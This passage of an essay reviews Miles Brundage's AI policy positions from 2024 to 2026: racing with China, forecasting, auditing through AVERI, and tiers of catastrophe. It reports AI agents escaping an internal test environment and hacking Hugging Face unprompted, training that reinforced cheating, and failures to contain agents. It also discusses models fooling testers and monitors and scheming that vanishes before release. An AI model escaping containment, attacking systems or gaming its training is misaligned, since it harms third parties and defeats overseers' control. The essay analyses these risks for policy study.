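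Brundage thought competition between countries would make this worse. Some people wanted democracies to race against autocracies, and Lovely named Altman as one of those promoting versions of this idea. Brundage replied that this zero-sum mentality raises the risk of corner-cutting and of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He thought Western countries would very likely stay well ahead of China, but that autocracies had enough chips and technical progress to build very sophisticated and dangerous systems anyway.

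This is a good argument against treating victory as a safety plan. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead so that there is time to be cautious, since a country could delay a release with a two-year lead but not with a two-week one. Brundage's alternative was cooperation, starting with assurances that Western AI did not threaten other countries' safety or the stability of their regimes. He knew many people would find this naive, and answered that the world had often managed catastrophic risks through international cooperation. He also identified a problem familiar from arms control, that it is hard to prove compliance without giving away secrets, which for an AI lab might include how to copy its model.

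He did not think having fewer developers was an easy answer. Spreading AI development across many organisations makes a harmful concentration of power less likely, but it also spreads the available safety experts more thinly. He raised the possibility of letting several countries veto very large uses of computing power, though he admitted this might be hard to put into practice.

In the post, Brundage wrote little about how a catastrophe would happen. He mentioned that people might misuse AI, but he did not rank misuse against accidents or loss of control. The only "misalignment" he wrote about was between private and societal interests.

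### Forecasting and "Time's Up for AI Policy"

Brundage also changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) had told effective altruists, many of whom spent a lot of time estimating when AGI would arrive, that better estimates would be less useful than they seemed. He argued that, apart from extremes such as one year versus a hundred, most of what needed doing was the same on any timeline, including basic safety research and a serious start on regulation. He and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but he said this hadn't helped them prepare that much.

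One reader objected that the timing of AGI matters a great deal for very expensive projects, because doubling the chance that it arrives within ten years can double a project's value. Brundage conceded that funding an AI lab might be one such project.

In the departure post he still held that many policies make sense whenever AGI arrives, but he now doubted that governments would adopt them, because "most policymakers won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent." He gave the example of COVID, which followed years of warnings about pandemics. He had therefore underrated how useful forecasts could be for persuading policymakers. He added that the urgency had to be real and that someone had to explain it credibly. He thought an independent researcher could do this better than someone in industry, whose claims people often dismissed as hype.

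Two months later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which had unusually strong results in mathematics and programming. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI exceeding human performance "in nearly every cognitive domain" was almost certain to be built and deployed within a few years. In 2015 he had allowed that this might take "decades or more."

He reasoned that language models first learn a great deal by imitating text from the internet and then improve through trial and error, which with enough attempts can take them past humans at "any well-defined task." Companies had only begun to scale up this second stage. They were also building bigger data centres and using AI to automate more of their own research. He thought progress required no new paradigm, and that only a war over AI or a catastrophe followed by a government crackdown would stop it.

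The step from "well-defined" tasks to nearly every domain is the weakest part of his argument. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model gets clear feedback on each attempt, but a legal strategy or a management decision is much harder to score. Brundage admitted that he had no "airtight argument," and he asked readers to "please, please trust me" that the predictions of AI companies' chief executives were not hype. He was almost certain about what AI would be able to do, but he did not claim that disaster was equally likely.

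His advice also became more urgent. In October he had said the field lacked many of the policy ideas it needed. Now he thought there was no time for "10,000 more papers," except on what to do once superhuman AI exists. He had recently decided that security should come first, because a government can't control AI if thieves can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. He therefore wanted government and industry to work together to build secure chips and data centres.

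Brundage wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States and far more government expertise, including more AI engineers with security clearances, by the end of 2025 at the latest. He also called for dramatic improvements in companies' safety culture and significant progress in international talks on military AI. In October 2024 he had left open whether the world was on track to be ready for AGI. Readers could use these demands to judge whether it was. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2025.

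## Ranking the worst outcomes and judging how hard safety is, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Brundage argued publicly with his former employer, OpenAI, about GPT-2, a language model he had helped it release in stages in 2019. The argument was set off by OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, the only way to prepare is to practise on today's systems and treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power," which the company said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

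Brundage praised most of the document but said it got the history wrong. Nolan reported that Brundage wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view the release was an early case of iterative deployment. The 2019 report he wrote with Solaiman and others supports him, because it attributed the delay to fears of misuse, which don't require a theory about AGI. OpenAI also seems to have adjusted the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi quoted a version in which the company "didn't release the model," while the text on its website reads "initially didn't release."

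Brundage cared about the history because of what it implied for future models. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are considered alarmists and must provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

When the evidence about a new model's danger is inconclusive, as it usually is, the burden of proof decides whether the model is released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see a 2% chance that a model would help somebody cause $500 billion of damage. Holding it back for three months would cost $1 billion and reveal whether the danger is real. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the delay is well worth the cost. But a company that demanded overwhelming evidence of danger would release the model, because a 2% chance falls far short of that.

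Taken literally, the opposite rule, that developers must prove a model safe, would stop a company from releasing anything, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm. Brundage did not ask for this. Zvi argued well for a middle position, saying that the fears about GPT-2 look silly in hindsight but that a staged release tests such fears while the developer can still turn the model off. OpenAI also wrote elsewhere in its document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, so the document is less one-sided than the GPT-2 passage suggests.

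OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that staff noticed while using a long-running model internally, and that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, but its response also looks a lot like the caution that Brundage was defending.

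### Two tiers of disaster

Brundage ranked the possible outcomes of AI most fully in his post *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*. *Lessons from Miles Brundage*, Buteau's collection of quotations from Brundage's posts, dates it to 22 February 2026. In the post, Brundage admitted that the United States was well behind the deadline he had set for comprehensive regulation, the end of 2025.

Brundage divided bad outcomes into two tiers. He thought that, at best, people would "just barely avoid" some of the worst cases, and that they would probably not avoid all of the merely very bad ones. The table sorts his examples by cause, which he did not do himself.

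| | Worst cases | Very bad, but not the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An AI-enabled biological weapon kills billions | Smaller AI-enabled terror attacks kill thousands or millions |
| Loss of control | Rogue AI takeover | No example |
| Concentrated power | Stable totalitarianism across the world | Stable totalitarianism in at least a few countries for a few decades |
| Social disruption | No example | An unjust economic transition, with much suffering and suicide; widespread AI addiction and psychosis; a rushed transformation of education |

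Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power all appear among the worst cases, and Brundage did not say which he considered most likely. Totalitarianism is included because it would be "stable." Dictatorships usually end, but one that used AI to watch and police everybody might not, and it would then be an existential risk even if it killed few people. His second tier includes an attack that kills millions, which is still a catastrophe by any ordinary definition.

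Oddly, he gave no example of a smaller loss of control, in which AI systems escape their developers' supervision and do damage before people stop them. One occurred five months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment and, without being instructed to, hacked Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain their agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI (2026)).

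Brundage's reaction to the break-in is hard to find. Forlini (2026) quoted several prominent critics of OpenAI's silence, but not him, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, he posted a speech and wrote that it was still urgent for AI company employees to get involved, as he had also advised in 2024. He gave no sign of having the attack in mind.

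### What "80/20" means

Brundage wanted to "80/20" AI policy, by which he meant removing 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort that people would have made if AI had progressed more slowly and serious governance had started earlier. He was not sure that even this was possible.

The 80% is a figure of speech, because Brundage gave no probability of catastrophe in this post or in the one that launched AVERI a month earlier. He wrote only that without much more effort, people would "almost certainly" stumble into a lot of avoidable harm and "possibly" into one of the worst cases. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, removing four fifths of it would leave 10%, which is still terrifying. If it were 5%, the same reduction would leave 1%.

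Brundage also thought there were too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously, so auditors should concentrate on a few dozen at most and on a narrow set of risks. He agreed that the 70th most capable company might be able to cause significant harm within a year or so, but he was concentrating on companies like the 7th and wasn't confident of success even with those.

This plan suits some of his worst cases better than others. A rogue AI takeover or a global dictatorship would probably require one of the most capable systems in the world, so it makes sense to watch the leading companies. A terrorist can go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards, and if the 70th company's model is good enough, careful work at the other 69 doesn't help much. Protection against terrorists has to come from outside the labs. Brundage regretted that governments had not spent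 2025 ordering vaccines in advance, patching open-source software or lowering the price of far-UVC light, which kills germs in the air.

### How hard he thinks safety is

Brundage thought a disaster was avoidable but might happen anyway. He wrote that making AI safe is not trivial, but not "basically impossible as some claim" either. People in a hurry often botch things they could have done safely, and he thought AI companies were in a great hurry and, by their own admission, cut corners to avoid falling behind. Nobody outside a company was required to check whether it followed its own safety policy.

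He illustrated this with photographs of the Volkswagen emissions scandal and of the pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, where an accident killed tens of thousands of people. Neither disaster came from an unsolved scientific problem. Volkswagen could build cleaner cars, but it sold cars with software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

His view of the technical problem had become firmer. In November 2024 he hoped that "evidence that safety is easy" would soon appear, but told readers to prepare for other possibilities. In March 2025 he wrote that securing AI systems isn't trivial, though he had "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible." By 2026 he said much the same about safety as a whole. The triage post contains no technical argument for this view, which is a gap because much of his position depends on it.

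He offered other reasons for hope. Most people don't want to kill everyone, so safeguards need not be perfect. Companies have a selfish interest in at least minimal caution. Many people will use AI for good purposes without being forced to, and AI itself will help with safety research and society's defences. But the goodwill of most people is little reassurance about bioweapons, since a small group could use one, and a misaligned AI could not be relied on to help with safety research.

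Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the problem is far harder. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Developers may find out which goals they have produced only when the system is powerful enough to pursue them freely. By then it is too late to correct a mistake, so they would have to succeed at the first attempt. If this is right, even a patient company would fail, so corner-cutting is not the main problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

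Zvi raised a narrower objection, that stacking safeguards adds less protection than it appears to, which also counts against Brundage's hope that imperfect safeguards will be enough. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection, as the aviation and nuclear industries do, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose safety training fails one time in ten, and each of four further layers, such as testing and monitoring, also misses one problem in ten. If the failures are independent, all five happen together once in 100,000 times. But a model that can fool its testers can probably fool its monitors too, because both take much the same skills. Zvi guessed that the four extra layers amount to one second chance at most, which with these invented numbers would mean a failure at least once in 100 times.

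Both Brundage and the pessimists could cite the events of summer 2026 as evidence. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for the break-in, and that the training had then reinforced it. Training had produced behaviour that nobody at OpenAI wanted, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But people discovered the attack, investigated it and could still change how they trained the next model, which fits Brundage's view that safety is difficult but manageable. This doesn't refute the pessimists, who worry about systems that would leave nobody able to investigate.

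Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The break-in counts against the view that current AI is just a tool, since tools don't usually attack other companies unprompted. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better containment and monitoring are ordinary engineering.

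In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argued that people could support outside audits whether they saw AI as a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one, because in either case companies should not check their own work. Industries grew up to make electrical products and online payments safe without anyone having to believe the world was at risk. This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, because an auditor's confirmation that a company followed its safety plan is not much use if nobody knows how to write a plan that would work.

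### Whether anyone checks

Two days after the triage post, Anthropic loosened its central safety commitment, which strengthened the evidence that AI companies are in a hurry. It had promised to pause development of potentially dangerous models, but Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic was openly saying that its caution depended on its rivals, which is the problem Brundage wrote about with Askell and Hadfield in a 2019 paper.

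Brundage's complaint about the lack of outside checks needs more qualification. When he wrote, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish a safety policy but didn't require the policy to be good. New York's RAISE Act would soon require more detail, though he said the result could still be "detailed garbage." The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed its signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access, but he doubted that European enforcement would withstand American pressure. Some companies were also giving outside evaluators access voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, already under way the week he wrote, of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

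Illinois then passed roughly the kind of law he wanted. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the bill. But the audits become compulsory only on 1 January 2028, three years after Brundage predicted superhuman AI "in the next few years," and the revenue threshold probably exempts his 70th company. Congress had still not acted by September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Brundage had blamed industry lobbying for weakening the state laws, so a change in OpenAI's position would matter a lot if it lasts until there is a bill that would impose costs on the company.

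The break-in led OpenAI to give outside researchers more access. MINT Research reports that, for a review METR published in August, three researchers spent six days at the company and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board that the agents had shared. This went well beyond what Brundage had described in July 2025 as "last-minute, black-box product testing." But the terms agreed with OpenAI kept the review from covering how the behaviour arose in training, which is the part most relevant to misalignment. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, had argued in July that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models, because signs of scheming may appear partway through training and vanish before release.

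Such access is also voluntary, and Anthropic's retreat in February showed how voluntary commitments can change when competitors catch up. Legal duties to report incidents don't make up for this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported. Brundage's claim that no outsider *has* to check was therefore still largely true of the United States after the break-in, though companies were inviting more outsiders to check.

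### Auditing as his answer

Brundage launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, on 15 January 2026, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from judging their own work. AVERI mainly develops methods and standards for other auditors, though it also runs pilot audits. Brundage presented it as an answer to his older worry that rivals would cut corners. In an April interview for *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models. The Volkswagen scandal shows why this matters, since the cars passed the official tests and the fault lay with the company.

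He also asked several AI systems to score how closely outsiders had scrutinised AI and other technologies over the years. AI scored far below technologies that could kill fewer people in a single accident. Scrutiny usually rose slowly over decades or jumped after an accident with many deaths. Brundage told readers not to take the details seriously, which is sensible because the scores came from AI systems. But if the pattern is real, demanding overwhelming evidence of danger before acting will often mean waiting until people have died.

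In 2024 Brundage raised the difficulty of auditing without exposing secrets, and in August 2026 AVERI tested a method for doing it. AVERI ran confidential safety questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside secure hardware. MINT Research explains that Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. The pilot was incomplete, because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services helped verify the hardware. The public also can't learn from the pilot whether the model is safe, because AVERI gave its results only to Google.

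Asked on X whether Google had paid for this, Brundage replied that AVERI took no compensation. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. Larger audits will need more money, and he suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or companies could pay for their auditors but not choose them. He was most confident that an explicit policy was needed, because otherwise auditors would gradually come to depend on the companies they inspect and lower their standards, as he thought had happened in financial auditing.
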